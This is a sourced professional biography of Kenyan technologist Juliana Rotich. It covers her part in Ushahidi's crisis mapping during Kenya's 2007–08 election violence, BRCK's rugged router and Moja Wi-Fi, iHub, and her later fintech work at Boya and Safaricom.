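# Juliana Rotich: a professional biography

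## Education, early IT work and the founding of Ushahidi

Juliana Rotich (born 1977) is a Kenyan technologist and entrepreneur. She co-founded Ushahidi, a non-profit whose free software maps reports from the public, and BRCK, a Nairobi company that makes a rugged internet router. She later led a financial-technology unit at the mobile operator Safaricom. She has also sat on Kenyan and international bodies that advise on data, technology and artificial intelligence.

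Rotich comes from the Rift Valley in western Kenya and went to high school in Nairobi, where she chaired the computer club. In 2013 she told TechCentral, a South African technology news site, that many of its members also belonged to the badminton club, "I guess because they were both seen as geeky activities". She moved to the United States at 18 and earned a degree from the University of Missouri–Kansas City. The MIT Media Lab's short biography, *Juliana Rotich*, lists her subject as information technology. The African Leadership Institute's *Juliana Rotich* and TechCentral both list it as computer science, which is more likely to be correct.

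Rotich began her first job in January 1999, at the telecoms company Sprint. The Kenyan website Paukwa gives her title as accounts specialist, while Rotich told TechCentral that she set up routers and did other "hardcore techie work". She may have done both, since she stayed six and a half years. Because the pay was low, she took a second job as a network operations engineer at a small data centre, where the connection was so direct that she felt she could hug the internet. Hawken (2014), in *Juliana Rotich*, lists her next jobs as accounts specialist at InterCall from 2005, email and database specialist at National Seminars Group, and data analyst at Hewitt Associates in 2007 and 2008. By then she had worked with networks and databases for about nine years, but she came to Ushahidi through blogging.

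Rotich wrote as Afromusing, the name of her blog and Twitter account. *Social Media and Post-Election Crisis in Kenya* (Makinen and Kuira, 2008) lists Afromusing among Kenya's widely used blogs. She contributed to AfriGadget, a blog on African inventions and repairs run by Erik Hersman, and edited environmental coverage for Global Voices, an international network that collects bloggers' writing. Her Global Voices posts covered the burning of Kenya's Mau Forest, genetically modified food in South Africa and, at some length, the large cars that United Nations staff drove around Nairobi.

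In 2007 TED held its TEDGlobal conference in Arusha, Tanzania, and paid for 100 fellows to attend. Rotich and Hersman were both fellows, according to OkayAfrica's *These 10 African Innovators Are Among the New TEDGlobal 2017 Fellows* (2017). According to TechCentral, Rotich met Hersman there, as well as Ory Okolloh, a Kenyan lawyer who wrote the political blog Kenyan Pundit. Within months the three were working on the same website.

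### The election crisis of 2007–08

Kenya voted on 27 December 2007. Early results favoured the opposition leader, Raila Odinga. Then the announcements slowed, and three days after the vote the electoral commission declared President Mwai Kibaki the winner by about 230,000 votes, while some of its members publicly questioned the count. Riots broke out in Nairobi and the government banned live broadcasts. On 1 January, outside the western town of Eldoret, a mob burned a church sheltering people from Kibaki's ethnic group, the Kikuyu. Iazzolino, in *The power of the networks, networks of power*, writes that the violence of the following weeks killed 1,200 people and displaced 350,000; other estimates of the displaced run as high as 600,000. The violence eased in February, and on the 28th the two rivals signed a power-sharing agreement that Kofi Annan had mediated.

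Rotich was visiting family in Eldoret. She photographed the polling stations on election day and, once the killing began, posted short bulletins on refugee movements, fuel shortages and closed roads, some by text message. Ethan Zuckerman (2008) describes this work in detail in *Kenya*, a draft book chapter, though with some partiality, since he had co-founded Global Voices. The Berkman Center's *Blogs, SMS, and the Kenyan Election*, written at the time, is equally positive about the news that she and Okolloh relayed from around Eldoret.

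The same phones carried text messages urging people to drive Kikuyu neighbours out of their houses. The government responded with a mass text, which Rotich received, threatening to prosecute anyone who forwarded such messages. Later that year she and Joshua Goldstein wrote about the problem in a case study for Harvard's Berkman Center, which researches the internet. In *Mobile Phones, the Internet and Kenya's 2007-08 Presidential Election Crisis* (2008), a summary on his blog In An African Minute, Goldstein wrote that mobile phones and the internet had helped mobs to organise and citizens to report on them. Anyone who opened a public channel for reports in January 2008 therefore had to worry about what people would send through it.

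Okolloh had asked readers of Kenyan Pundit to send her incidents that the press was leaving out, and the volume soon overwhelmed her. On 3 January she asked whether any "techies" would build a map of the violence and destruction using Google Maps. Hersman, in Florida, sketched a design and telephoned David Kobia, a Kenyan programmer in Alabama who ran the discussion forum Mashada. Kobia wrote most of the code over a weekend. According to The History of the Web's *How to Use the Web to Show the Truth*, he was driving through Georgia to see friends when Hersman called, and turned the car round. The site, which they called Ushahidi (Swahili for "testimony"), was live by 9 January.

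Okolloh had gone back to Johannesburg by then, so Rotich was the only one of the four people usually listed as founders who was in Kenya. Her Twitter messages, which Global Voices' *Kenya* (2008) reprinted a week later, show that on 7 January she was asking for geographical data on Eldoret for the "Google Mashup site" and meeting the Red Cross and the online shop Mama Mike's about a page for donations. Zuckerman credits her and another blogger, Daudi Were, with persuading Kenyan non-governmental organisations to promote the site and with bringing in reports from people who did not use the web. The accounts from 2008 credit Okolloh with the idea for the site, though some later profiles, including Paukwa's, present it as Rotich's.

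### How the first site worked

Ushahidi is an example of crowdsourcing, which means collecting information from many members of the public instead of from a fixed staff. Putting such reports on a map during an emergency is called crisis mapping. In a 2009 article, *Ushahidi, or ‘testimony’*, Okolloh explains how Ushahidi combined the two.

Witnesses sent reports by text message or through a form on the website. The form asked what had happened and where, accepted photographs and video, and required no registration. Web reports went straight into a queue, while a volunteer had to type in each text message by hand. Another volunteer then checked the report, phoning or emailing the sender if contact details were available, and comparing anonymous reports with the press and other sources. Were did much of this checking, using government statements, information from aid agencies and news stories,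 as The Christian Science Monitor's *Cellphone and Internet access helps* described at the time. Volunteers merged reports of the same incident into one record with a place and a time, and published it as a point on the map. They published credible reports that nobody could confirm with a label saying they were unconfirmed, and held back anything plainly false or inflammatory.

This was slow, and Okolloh called the approval process "rather ad hoc". She argued that some information was better than none during a news blackout, though she did not claim that the reports met press standards of accuracy. She also argued that with enough reports, the false ones would become apparent. Her one good example was a report of fighting in the north-eastern town of Garissa, which several other people contradicted within hours. That correction depended on other people in Garissa knowing about the site and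 writing to it, so her argument is much weaker for a village with only one phone.

Sources differ widely on how many people used the site. Okolloh wrote that "over 250" people had begun to share information through it. The New York museum MoMA describes a corps of 45,000 citizen journalists, and Hawken and Paukwa repeat that number but call them users. In *Ushahidi*, a 2017 interview, Rotich gives 450,000, which appears to be a slip for 45,000. The larger figures may count visitors, and Okolloh's may count only people who submitted information. Her figure is preferable for the number of contributors because she ran the site and wrote soonest after the event.

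*Crisis Mapping Kenya's Election Violence* (2008), a post by Patrick Meier on the blog iRevolutions, describes an early attempt to test Ushahidi's Kenyan reports against other sources. Meier and Kate Brodock did the research for the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative. With a colleague, they coded violent and peaceful events from 27 December to 27 January as reported by national newspapers, radio and television, by about a dozen bloggers, and on Ushahidi. The press reported death counts first but missed many of the incidents that led up to deaths. Ushahidi's reports covered a wider area than either the press or the bloggers, always gave a specific location, and included a significant number of violent events that neither had reported.

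This evidence is encouraging but limited. Meier labelled the findings preliminary, the post lists them without the counts behind them, and he later went to work for Ushahidi. The most striking result is that Ushahidi's reports and the press reports did not overlap geographically. This could mean that the site reached places where no journalist went. It also means that the volunteers had no press stories from those places to check anonymous reports against, which was one of their main methods.

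### From one map to an organisation

Other groups wanted the tool almost at once. In May 2008, a South African project used it to record attacks on immigrants, and Ushahidi won $25,000 in a software competition. A grant from Humanity United, a foundation that works against slavery and mass atrocities, paid for a rebuilt version that any group could install and adapt. The team released the code as open source, so others may copy and change it freely. Ushahidi calls each separate use of the software a deployment.

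The team ran an early deployment itself, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, from 7 November 2008, and Okolloh acknowledges that it went badly. The Congo map had more planning and foreign press coverage than the Kenyan one but drew far fewer reports. People fleeing had no time to write, power cuts left phones dead, and some local organisations asked whether they would be paid. Many people feared reprisals if anyone learned that they had reported. Ushahidi responded that reports could be anonymous and general, such as a request for help with cholera in a named town, but it did not yet have detailed guidelines for the people reporting. The rebuilt software went a little further by letting organisations collect testimony on a private map and decide later what to publish.

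Rotich's title in these years was project director, according to Paukwa. Okolloh was executive director, and still held the post when Harvard Law School's *Ory Okolloh ’05* profiled her in 2010. Okolloh then left for Google, and in 2011 Rotich succeeded her and moved back to Kenya permanently. According to the journal's note on her in the 2017 interview, Rotich led the organisation for over four years before moving to its board. That fits a departure in 2015, and Wikipedia's *Juliana Rotich* gives the month as September. When TechCentral spoke to her in 2013, she was managing 25 people in eight time zones. Ushahidi was funded partly by foundations and technology companies and partly by clients who paid for custom maps, training and support.

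Ushahidi became well known for a deployment that took place before Rotich took over. On 12 January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti and killed more than 230,000 people, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010). Meier started a map within hours. Students at the Fletcher School, a graduate school of international affairs near Boston, managed it (Morrow, Mock and colleagues, *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project*, 2011). Rotich's organisation supplied the software, which Meier and the volunteers used to make the map.

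The procedure was the same as in Kenya, but on a much larger scale. Reports came from blogs, Twitter, Facebook and a single text number, 4636, to which Haitians could send their location and what they needed. According to ICT4Peace, a foundation concerned with technology in crises, several local and international bodies, including the US military, got the number working in a matter of days. Volunteers abroad read the messages, worked out where each came from, and mapped trapped people, medical emergencies and shortages of food, water and shelter. The project received nearly 40,000 reports, which the volunteers turned into nearly 4,000 distinct events on the map.

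That ratio gives some idea of where the labour went. According to CommBox's summary of the Institute of Peace report, the hardest part was verifying and ranking the many messages, which volunteers did by hand with improvised methods that proved sufficient. Responders in Haiti soon began to use the map's reports when deciding where to send help. The established relief system concentrated on passing information between teams of responders, and the map added requests from Haitians themselves. This is evidence that responders used the map, but it does not show how many Haitians got help they would otherwise have missed, which is much harder to determine.

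The Haiti response changed how the volunteers worked with professionals. They agreed on working methods with the UN humanitarian official Andrej Verity and established aid groups, and Ushahidi helped set up the Standby Task Force, a group of trained mappers who could start as soon as a crisis broke. When the Libyan civil war intensified in March 2011, Verity asked the volunteers for help. "They were willing to listen," he said in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Open Source for Humanitarian Action*, which described the practical effect as too early to judge. The Libyan map was password-protected at first, a sensible precaution because publishing a location during a war can get someone killed. A public version followed some days later.

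### The empty maps

In 2010 Ushahidi launched Crowdmap, a hosted service that let anyone create a map without running a server, which had been the main technical obstacle. *Mapping the Maps* (Bailard 2012), a study for the media-development organisation Internews, examined the maps people had made with it. According to DemocracySpot's *Ushahidi in (Sobering) Numbers*, which sets out the study's results, 93% of the 12,757 Crowdmaps had fewer than ten reports, leaving around 900 with ten or more. Of all the maps, 94% had a single user, and the owners of 61% had changed nothing, so those maps still showed the sample report they came with. ICTworks, a site about technology in development work, discussed the same figures in a debate headed "Dead Ushahidi".

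Some of this is less damning than it sounds, because creating a Crowdmap was free and many of the untouched ones must have been people trying it out for five minutes. But the figures do weaken a common measure of success, the total number of deployments and posts. In the 2017 interview Rotich cited 90,000 deployments and 6.5 million posts in 160 countries as indicators of Ushahidi's reach. That averages 72 posts per deployment, but if the later maps resembled the ones in the Internews study, a few very busy maps account for most of the posts and the typical deployment has almost none. Maps were also very easy to abandon because they took so little time to make. Rotich said the hosted version had cut setup time from thirty minutes to three.

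Ushahidi welcomed the study in a reply that MediaShift published (2012). The founders had been saying something similar from the beginning. In the first week Hersman wrote that the site was "just the tool" and that the hard work would fall to people in the field, and Okolloh said much the same in 2009. Rotich likewise said that checking accuracy depends on whoever runs the deployment, and that Ushahidi provides toolkits to help them plan it. This is a fair description of open-source software, but it leaves the weakest groups, with the fewest volunteers, responsible for the most difficult part of the job.

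Her own favourite counter-example was a map run by the Louisiana Bucket Brigade, an environmental group. The group began collecting residents' reports after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and went on to record pollution across the state. The map has gathered over 14,000 reports. She told TechCentral she liked that people kept contributing until they had "a body of evidence". The group had existed before the software and had its own reasons to keep asking for reports, which the people behind most of the empty maps presumably lacked.

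Another objection concerns who takes part. The academic paper *Turning the Spotlight on the Crowd* looks critically at the promise that anyone with a phone can contribute to a crisis map, and at who participates in practice. Kenya in 2008 had about 12 million mobile phones and 3 million internet users, so most people who could send Ushahidi a report could not see the map it appeared on. One remedy was the text alerts offered by the rebuilt software. Another, mentioned in Ushahidi's MediaShift piece, was to print the map.

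Ushahidi has outlasted most of the projects that started alongside it and continues as a non-profit software developer. In 2017 a former employee accused one of its executives of sexual harassment. The History of the Web calls the organisation's first response slow and ineffectual; Ushahidi dismissed the executive after an investigation. According to the undated profile *Ushahidi* on data.org, thousands of groups and millions of people use its tools. MIT Solve lists crisis response and human rights among its main fields, but its work has also extended beyond emergencies. In December 2023 its home page featured a World Vision project in Kenya's Tana River County, where women and young people in nine villages were adapting to climate change.

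## iHub, BRCK and her fellowships

### iHub

In 2008 and 2009 many of Nairobi's programmers belonged to Skunkworks, a group that met often to discuss technology in Kenya. At one meeting they debated whether they needed a space of their own. Erik Hersman, a regular at the meetings, took up the idea. Through Ushahidi, he sought money from Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic investor, and Hivos, a Dutch development organisation, according to Techpoint Africa's *Inside the iHub, Kenya's widely acclaimed tech headquarters*. The space opened in March 2010 as iHub, where technologists could work and meet.

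Members could work there, meet investors and get early help with a business idea. Hersman wrote in a post excerpted by Global Voices (2013) that such places exist to connect a community, not just to serve startups. Gearbox, a Nairobi workshop with shared machines for making hardware prototypes, later grew out of the same group of people.

Biographies describe Rotich's part in iHub differently. Design Indaba's *Juliana Rotich & Erik Hersman* (2015) credits both with establishing it, and TED's speaker biography calls her a founder. The Interaction 17 design conference lists her as a former trustee who helped bring revenue and donations into Ushahidi and related projects such as iHub. This last version is the easiest to support, because Hersman had the idea and sought the first funding, and Rotich did not move back to Kenya until the year after iHub opened. In a 2013 talk, Rotich said that "we"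 set up iHub to give something back to the local technologists who had helped Ushahidi in its early days. She is a founder in the sense that she co-founded Ushahidi, the organisation that started iHub.

iHub had trouble paying for itself. Hersman told Disrupt Africa's *Africa's new mega incubator* (2019) that it made a profit until he stepped back in 2013 and nearly broke even for the next three years. But it relied on donors, so a profit did not mean that members and clients were covering the costs. Bitange Ndemo, a former permanent secretary in Kenya's information ministry, said the consulting business was doing badly by 2016. That year Hersman announced four new investors, Ndemo among them. In the end one of the four, Miguel Granier, bought iHub outright. Granier's fund had also invested in BRCK.

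Under Granier, iHub moved to a building with twice the space and stopped offering free desks, which annoyed some users. It still made no profit. In 2019 he sold it for an undisclosed price to Co-Creation Hub, a Lagos incubator that had charged for workspace from early on. iHub kept its name and local management, and its *About us* page still lists it as part of the Nigerian group.

### A router for power cuts

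BRCK also began with Hersman. Flying home from a telecoms trade fair in Cape Town in 2011, he wondered why Africans were using routers and modems designed for other places, and sketched a brick-shaped router with a large battery. He tells the story on BRCK's blog, in a set of posts headed by *5 Business Lessons from Riding a Motorcycle in Nairobi*. He and Jon Shuler built the early versions, while Brian Muita and others at Ushahidi wrote the firmware, the software that runs the device. Ageng'o (2013) adds in *The BRCK, Wireless Router with Internal Battery, Fails Over to 4G Internet* that the team milled a case at the University of Nairobi's FabLab.

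Rotich, as Ushahidi's executive director, revealed the device at a technology conference a couple of weeks before Ushahidi opened a Kickstarter campaign in May 2013, according to Kicktraq's *Ushahidi Raising Kickstarter Funding for Rugged Hotspot BRCK*. She told TechCentral that most existing hardware was "too delicate to travel with" and too complicated for non-experts. The campaign asked for $125,000 and raised $172,107, according to the competition site HeroX.

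In a blackout an ordinary router loses power, and the wired connection often fails too. BRCK had an 8,000 milliampere-hour battery that ran it for about eight hours. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, gives the battery life as 24 hours, but Rotich and the company said eight. When the wired connection dropped, BRCK switched automatically to a mobile network through a SIM card. About 20 devices could share the connection over Wi-Fi.

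A post on BRCK's blog describes a blackout across all of Kenya, after which the power company switched everything back on at once. For three to five minutes, about 400 volts ran through lines meant for 240, and the internet provider Zuku lost 3,000 routers. BRCK's engineers decided that their power system had to survive such a surge. The router they sold accepted 4 to 18 volts at its charging socket. Outside that range, or if someone wired it backwards, it stopped charging and ran on its battery until the supply recovered. It could also charge directly from a solar panel or a car battery, as the team did on a trip to Lake Turkana in Kenya's northern desert.

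VOA quoted a description of the case as dust-proof and weather-proof, which may overstate its protection. BRCK rated a small computer that screwed onto the bottom of the router at IP51, which means it was protected against dripping water and most dust.

Ushahidi planned to manufacture a first run of 2,000 routers in Shenzhen, China, and BRCK became a separate company in October 2013. The router cost $199 until February 2015, when the price rose to $249.99 with an antenna included. The company raised the price because it had set the old one before many design changes and wanted more realistic margins. Shipping began in July 2014, and by February 2015 BRCK had sold over 2,000 units to 54 countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Brck.org*. That is only about 37 per country on average. At $199 each, 2,000 routers would have brought in roughly $400,000, compared with the $1.7 million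 the Forum says BRCK had raised to finish the product and bring it to market.

### The argument of her TED talk

Rotich presented BRCK at the TEDGlobal conference in June 2013, days after the Kickstarter campaign closed. In her talk, *Meet BRCK, Internet access built for Africa*, she said that the industrial and scientific revolutions had reached the world's continents unevenly, but that undersea cables were now connecting Africa to everyone else. She said blackouts and expensive communication still got in the way. She had never had to deal with a blackout when she lived in Chicago, but in Nairobi each one cut off her work and sent her looking for another modem. A call to Rwanda or Ghana cost her thirty Kenyan shillings, while a call to the United States or China cost five.

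Rotich thought engineers had designed modems for places with constant electricity and internet access. Ushahidi wanted to work out what a modem has to do in Nairobi before choosing the technology. Most African towns had at least a 3G signal, so the mobile network was the obvious backup. She argued that a device that worked for Nairobi's programmers would also help small businesses and could reduce the cost of connecting. She was open about the difficulties. Team members had carried components from the United States in their luggage "like mules" and had to deal with customs officers. Local investors did not finance hardware, so the team had turned to Kickstarter.

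The reliability part of this argument held up fairly well. The router did roughly what she had promised, and it found buyers in 54 countries, which suggests the problem was not limited to Kenya. She had imagined attaching a weather station to it, and BRCK staff later set one up on the Tanzanian island of Pemba. Other features she described in the talk were more ambitious than those of the product. She expected the router to hold several SIM cards and move to whichever network was fastest, but the company describes the finished version as switching from a wired line to a 3G provider.

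A shared router can spread the price of one connection over many people. Hersman discussed this with eLimu, a Kenyan education company whose tablets each needed their own SIM card. A single BRCK could download new lessons at midnight, and the tablets could copy them over Wi-Fi the next morning. But a router does not make the data itself cheaper, and Hersman came to see data prices as the main obstacle.

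He reached that conclusion in late December 2014, after the first routers had shipped. BRCK interviewed people in Kenya about what kept them offline, and the answer was "definitely about affordability". Hersman estimated from further research that in almost every African country only 20% of smartphone owners could pay for regular internet access, and that cheaper subscriptions would add just another 10%. Such a uniform ratio across the continent would be surprising. His general point is more convincing, since he also cites a finding that a gigabyte of mobile data cost 17.49% of average income in Africa and 0.84% in North America. Rotich had raised the issue of cost in 2013, but most of her talk was about people who already had a connection and lost it during power cuts.

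### Two organisations called BRCK

BRCK Inc. made and sold the routers. BRCK.org was its non-profit affiliate, and Rotich was the affiliate's executive director by early 2017. The two are easy to confuse, and the World Economic Forum's profile of the company has the non-profit's name at the top.

Her connection to the company was looser. Interaction 17 lists her on its founding team, but Afrikan Heroes, an African startup news site, names only Hersman, Shuler, Philip Walton and Reg Orton as founders. In 2018 Hersman thanked her among the people who had believed in BRCK when it was only a sketch in his notebook. "Founding team" seems a fair description, since she led the organisation that launched the product while others did the engineering.

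BRCK.org was meant to bring reliable technology to places with poor infrastructure and to campaign for internet access and literacy. Rotich was in charge of partnerships. The conference biography lists no projects or results, so her work there is difficult to judge. The company, which Hersman ran, made the move into public Wi-Fi.

### From routers to free Wi-Fi

BRCK Inc. first targeted schools, working for two years on the Kio Kit, a digital teaching package. It gave up because schools took too long to decide and unsold stock was expensive to hold. In 2016 it raised $3 million from investors including Jean and Steve Case and TED, according to Launch Base Africa's *Five Times African Founders Rebounded from Startup Failures*.

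BRCK's next product was a free public Wi-Fi service called Moja, Swahili for "one", which launched in June 2018. The company installed a larger router, the SupaBRCK, on buses and minibuses in Kenya and Rwanda. Each router could store content and connect passengers to the internet. Businesses paid for advertisements, surveys, app downloads and space for their content, and this money was supposed to cover the cost of everyone's access. MIT Solve's *Moja Public WiFi* describes a later version in which people earned points by watching advertisements or answering surveys and exchanged them for time online.

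It grew quickly, reaching 300,000 monthly users by January 2019. In February, BRCK bought Surf, a Kenyan network of fixed hotspots with about 200,000 more users. The combined network had 2,700 access points, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya's BRCK acquires ISP Surf*. By November, BRCK was counting 7 million sessions a month and expanding into South Africa.

In *Black Heroes of the Internet* (October 2020), Nash called BRCK the largest public Wi-Fi provider in sub-Saharan Africa. The company had been a little more careful. After buying Surf, it described its network as the largest in East Africa and the second largest on the continent. Its announcement, as reported in Appsafrica's *BRCK acquires Surf to become one of the biggest public WiFi networks*, said "one of the largest" in sub-Saharan Africa. These statements could all be true if the bigger network was in North Africa. But none of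 them comes with figures for rival networks, and Nash was writing a tribute to Rotich, so the ranking is plausible but unconfirmed.

Despite its size, BRCK still needed money. In January 2019 it began trying to raise $10 million in equity and a similar amount in debt, according to TechCentral. Afrikan Heroes puts the company's total funding at $4.2 million, the same as its 2015 and 2016 rounds combined, so BRCK apparently never raised most of that equity. Hersman was in San Francisco looking for capital when the United States banned travel from Europe in March 2020, and he thought the ban had made his task twice as hard.

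During the pandemic, BRCK started a network in Mathare Valley, one of Nairobi's poorest and most crowded settlements, with support from a German government development programme. The network was meant to cover at least 600,000 people. Before any advertising, about 3,000 people used it each month. In its application to MIT Solve, which supports social ventures, Moja forecast 100,000 within a year. It also said that the team had spent all its resources on access, affordability and digital literacy, and still needed commercial partners to sustain the network.

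BRCK shut down in 2022. Launch Base Africa blames a lack of funding, a difficult market and Moja's failure to gain traction. Mwanaspoti's *Why six Kenyan promising tech start-ups fell in quick succession* blames Covid-19, which is believable because the business depended on people riding buses. The claim about traction makes more sense if it refers to the businesses that were supposed to pay for Moja, since the service had brought some 2 million people online by 2020. Rotich had moved on to other jobs by the time BRCK closed, and Hersman went into bitcoin mining.

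### Fellowships and prizes

TED's fellowship programme brings promising people to its conferences and gives them training and contacts. It chooses senior fellows from among its existing fellows, for a longer term. Rotich was a fellow in 2007, and TED's biography for her 2013 talk already calls her a Senior Fellow. Biographies keep using the title for years afterwards, so they don't reliably show when her term ended.

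The MIT Media Lab's Director's Fellowship connects the lab with people outside academia, who collaborate with its researchers without joining the faculty. An African Leadership Institute biography from when Rotich headed Ushahidi lists her as an MIT fellow, so she probably held the fellowship by 2015.

The Schwab Foundation, a sister organisation of the World Economic Forum, named Rotich Africa's Social Entrepreneur of the Year in 2011, the year she took over Ushahidi. The Forum also made her a Young Global Leader, probably by 2017, since the title is for people under 40. She spent part of 2018 at the German chemical company BASF. In 2019 Chancellor Angela Merkel presented her with the German Africa Foundation's German Africa Prize for her work on democracy, peace and technology.

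## Executive posts in industry, fintech and digital government

### BASF East Africa

Rotich left BRCK's non-profit affiliate in February 2017. On 21 May 2018, the chemical company BASF (2018) announced that she would run its East African business as Country Cluster Head. Her career until then had been in networks, software and non-profit management, but she had sat on BASF's Global Sustainability Advisory Council, which gave the company's executive directors an outside view, until April 2018.

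The announcement described the job in general terms, as leading operations in the region under a plan "to meet and exceed customer expectations". Rotich said she wanted to expand the company's presence in East Africa. Michael Gotsche, BASF's vice-president for Africa, said her appointment showed the quality of local talent.

She led the business until December 2018, according to her World Economic Forum profile, which gives no reason for her departure. Seven months is too short to judge her by the region's results, since a new manager would have spent most of that time working with her predecessor's budget and customers.

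### Boya

According to the same profile, Rotich next worked on a startup in fintech, or financial services delivered through software. The startup was "in stealth mode", meaning its product was not yet public. It was almost certainly Boya, because in October 2020 Nash described Rotich as Boya's co-founder and head of strategic partnerships.

Boya released a payment app in February 2020. Many Kenyan shops have no card machine but accept M-Pesa, Safaricom's mobile-money service, through a merchant scheme called Lipa na M-Pesa ("pay with M-Pesa"). Boya's customers could add a debit or credit card to their phones and use it to pay these merchants. Anthony Gacheru, the company's vice-president of growth, said in Nairobi Garage's *Spotlight on BOYA* (2020) that it worked with several payment processors, so it could deal with any bank in Kenya.

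Kenya reported its first Covid-19 case a month after the launch, which gave Boya another selling point because nobody had to hand over a card. It is unclear how many people used the app. Gacheru said Boya was "growing as expected" when asked about uptake, and talked about an easier payment process when asked about milestones. Nairobi Garage, which rented Boya its office space, did not press him.

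Boya then switched to selling expense cards to companies, and in early 2022 it joined Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and trains startups. Y Combinator's *Boya* gives the example of a pharmaceutical firm that issues Visa cards to its sales staff and tracks and limits what they spend. We Are Tech Africa adds that customers could get an overdraft, with a limit that rose as they used Boya more.

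Boya launched a virtual card for businesses in July 2023 at an event with executives from Visa and the bank DTB. In *Remarks by Mr. Ezra Chiloba, Director General, Communications Authority of Kenya* (2023), Chiloba addressed Alphas Sinja as Boya's co-founder and chief executive. Boya now also offers company mobile-money wallets, so employers can stop sending work funds to employees' personal numbers.

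Y Combinator names only Sinja and Robert Nyangate as founders and dates the company to 2021, while We Are Tech Africa dates it to 2019. This need not contradict Nash. Y Combinator's list is headed "Active Founders", so it would leave out anyone who had moved on. The business must have begun before 2021 if its app was available in February 2020, so 2021 may be the year the founders registered a new company or switched to expense cards. Rotich took a job at Safaricom in March 2022, around the end of Boya's time at Y Combinator. She worked at the company during its payment app period, but probably contributed little to the later growth of the card business.

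### M-Pesa

On 6 March 2007, Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, launched M-Pesa, a service that let people send money between basic phones without a bank account. Vodafone, the British telecoms group, had developed the idea with some funding from the UK government's aid department (Vodafone, *M-Pesa*, 2022). A customer gives cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits the same amount to the customer's phone account. The customer can then send it to another phone number, and the recipient can spend it or collect cash from a different agent.

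By its fifteenth anniversary, M-Pesa had more than 51 million customers and 465,000 businesses in seven African countries, according to FF News' *M-Pesa*. It had 600,000 agents and handled over 61 million transactions a day. It had also expanded into savings, insurance and credit. About 9 million people used a newer smartphone app, where other businesses could build their own small apps.

M-Pesa had by then overtaken phone calls as Safaricom's main source of income. In the six months to September 2021, it contributed about 40% of service revenue (what customers pay for calls, data and financial services), while voice contributed 34.2%, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard.

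M-Pesa's share of Safaricom's revenue kept rising. In July 2025, TechCabal's *Safaricom replaces enterprise head Cynthia Karuri-Kropac amid executive shakeup* (2025) put it at 44% and described voice and text revenue as flat. Khusoko's *Safaricom appoints Frankline Okata as chief enterprise business officer* (2025) reports that M-Pesa's revenue grew 15.2% in a year to 161.1 billion Kenyan shillings, out of a total of 364.3 billion. Over 30 million active users were moving more than 1.5 trillion shillings a month, so Safaricom earned a little under one shilling for every hundred they moved. An operator with margins like that depends on volume, which it can increase by having other companies build M-Pesa into their products.

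### Head of fintech integration

Rotich announced on Twitter on 15 March 2022 that she had joined Safaricom. Khusoko's *Juliana Rotich to head Safaricom’s fintech businesses* (2022) reproduces the post. CIO Africa's *Safaricom Appoints Juliana Rotich Head Of Fintech Solutions* gives her full title as "Head of Department – Fintech Integration Solutions". She already had ties to the company, as The Standard lists her as a board member of Safaricom Money Transfer Service Ltd at the time.

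The Standard, whose parent company also had Rotich on its board, reported that she would oversee Safaricom's financial products, including M-Shwari, Fuliza and KCB M-Pesa, which all offer credit by phone. This probably overstates her role. In February 2023, Safaricom's chief executive, Peter Ndegwa, appointed Esther Waititu as chief financial services officer. Business Today's *Safaricom shake up* describes Waititu as responsible for M-Pesa, the same three loan products and Safaricom's part in the Hustler Fund, a government small-loan scheme. From then on, at least, Rotich ran a department in a business that Waititu headed. Later biographies that shorten Rotich's title to "Head of FinTech" obscure this difference.

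The Doha Forum's biography of Rotich describes her work as developing "innovative fintech integrations for strategic stakeholders", which means connecting M-Pesa to other organisations' systems.

If a shop's website has no connection to Safaricom, for example, the customer types the shop's number and the amount into a phone, and someone at the shop matches the confirmation message to the order. With a connection, the website sends the amount to Safaricom, and the customer approves a request on their phone with a PIN. Safaricom then notifies the website, which can release the order automatically.

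Developers make these connections through Daraja, Swahili for "bridge", a Safaricom platform that lets them add M-Pesa to their own websites and apps. ITWeb Africa reported in November 2025 that businesses were increasingly doing so instead of relying on manual payments. M-Pesa had 42,000 outside developers in 2022, and TechTrendsKE's *Developers Take a Larger Role in Safaricom’s FinTech 2.0 Plans* (2026) reports more than 66,000 integrations by April 2026. These figures do not give a growth rate because developers and integrations are different measures.

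### How an M-Pesa overdraft works

Fuliza, an overdraft on the M-Pesa account, needs a closer connection because a bank has to lend money while the customer is making a payment. Two Kenyan banks, NCBA and KCB, provide the credit. Safaricom, which is not a bank, supplies the customers, the payment system and each customer's M-Pesa history.

A customer signs up for Fuliza by phone and receives a borrowing limit. Suppose she has 300 shillings in her account and owes a shop 500. M-Pesa would normally reject the payment, but with Fuliza it offers to cover the missing 200. If she accepts, the shop receives the full 500 and she owes the bank 200 shillings plus charges. When someone next sends her money, the system deducts the repayment before she can spend the rest.

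The customer sees one payment, but Safaricom and the bank have to agree on her limit, the amount lent, the charge and later the repayment. If their systems respond slowly, she has to wait at the till, so capacity is important. Safaricom's *Our technology* reports that in one year the company expanded capacity for Fuliza overdrafts by 96% and made the gateway for outside developers 33% more "robust", but does not explain how it measured robustness. It does not credit either improvement to a particular manager.

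M-Shwari and KCB M-Pesa are closer to ordinary bank accounts. The customer saves with the partner bank or applies to it for a loan, and the money moves in and out through M-Pesa. M-Shwari dates from 2012, KCB M-Pesa from 2015 and Fuliza from 2019, so others had designed the bank connections and negotiated their terms before Rotich took them over.

Critics of phone lending in Kenya argue that loans available in seconds are expensive and too easy to repeat, so people borrow for everyday spending and then borrow again to repay. A 7.5% fee on a one-month loan comes to 90% over a year if the borrower takes out a new loan every month. Lenders answer that an annual rate is misleading for a debt that lasts days or weeks, that small loans cost nearly as much to process as large ones, and that many of their customers have no collateral and could not borrow from a bank branch. This answer is reasonable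 for somebody who is occasionally short of a bus fare, but much weaker for the people the critics are worried about, who are in debt most of the time.

### Her work at Safaricom

At Safaricom, Rotich is most clearly linked to the company's first Fintech Innovation Week, which she co-hosted with George Njuguna in March 2022. Ndegwa, writing in Mwananchi, called it an internal event that brought developers, regulators and partners together to rethink financial products. It was fairly large for an internal event, with participants from at least eight African countries. BitKE reports that 62 teams competed in a hackathon, a contest to build software in a short time, as part of Safaricom's search for "the next M-PESA". Rotich had only just joined, so her colleagues must have done most of the planning.

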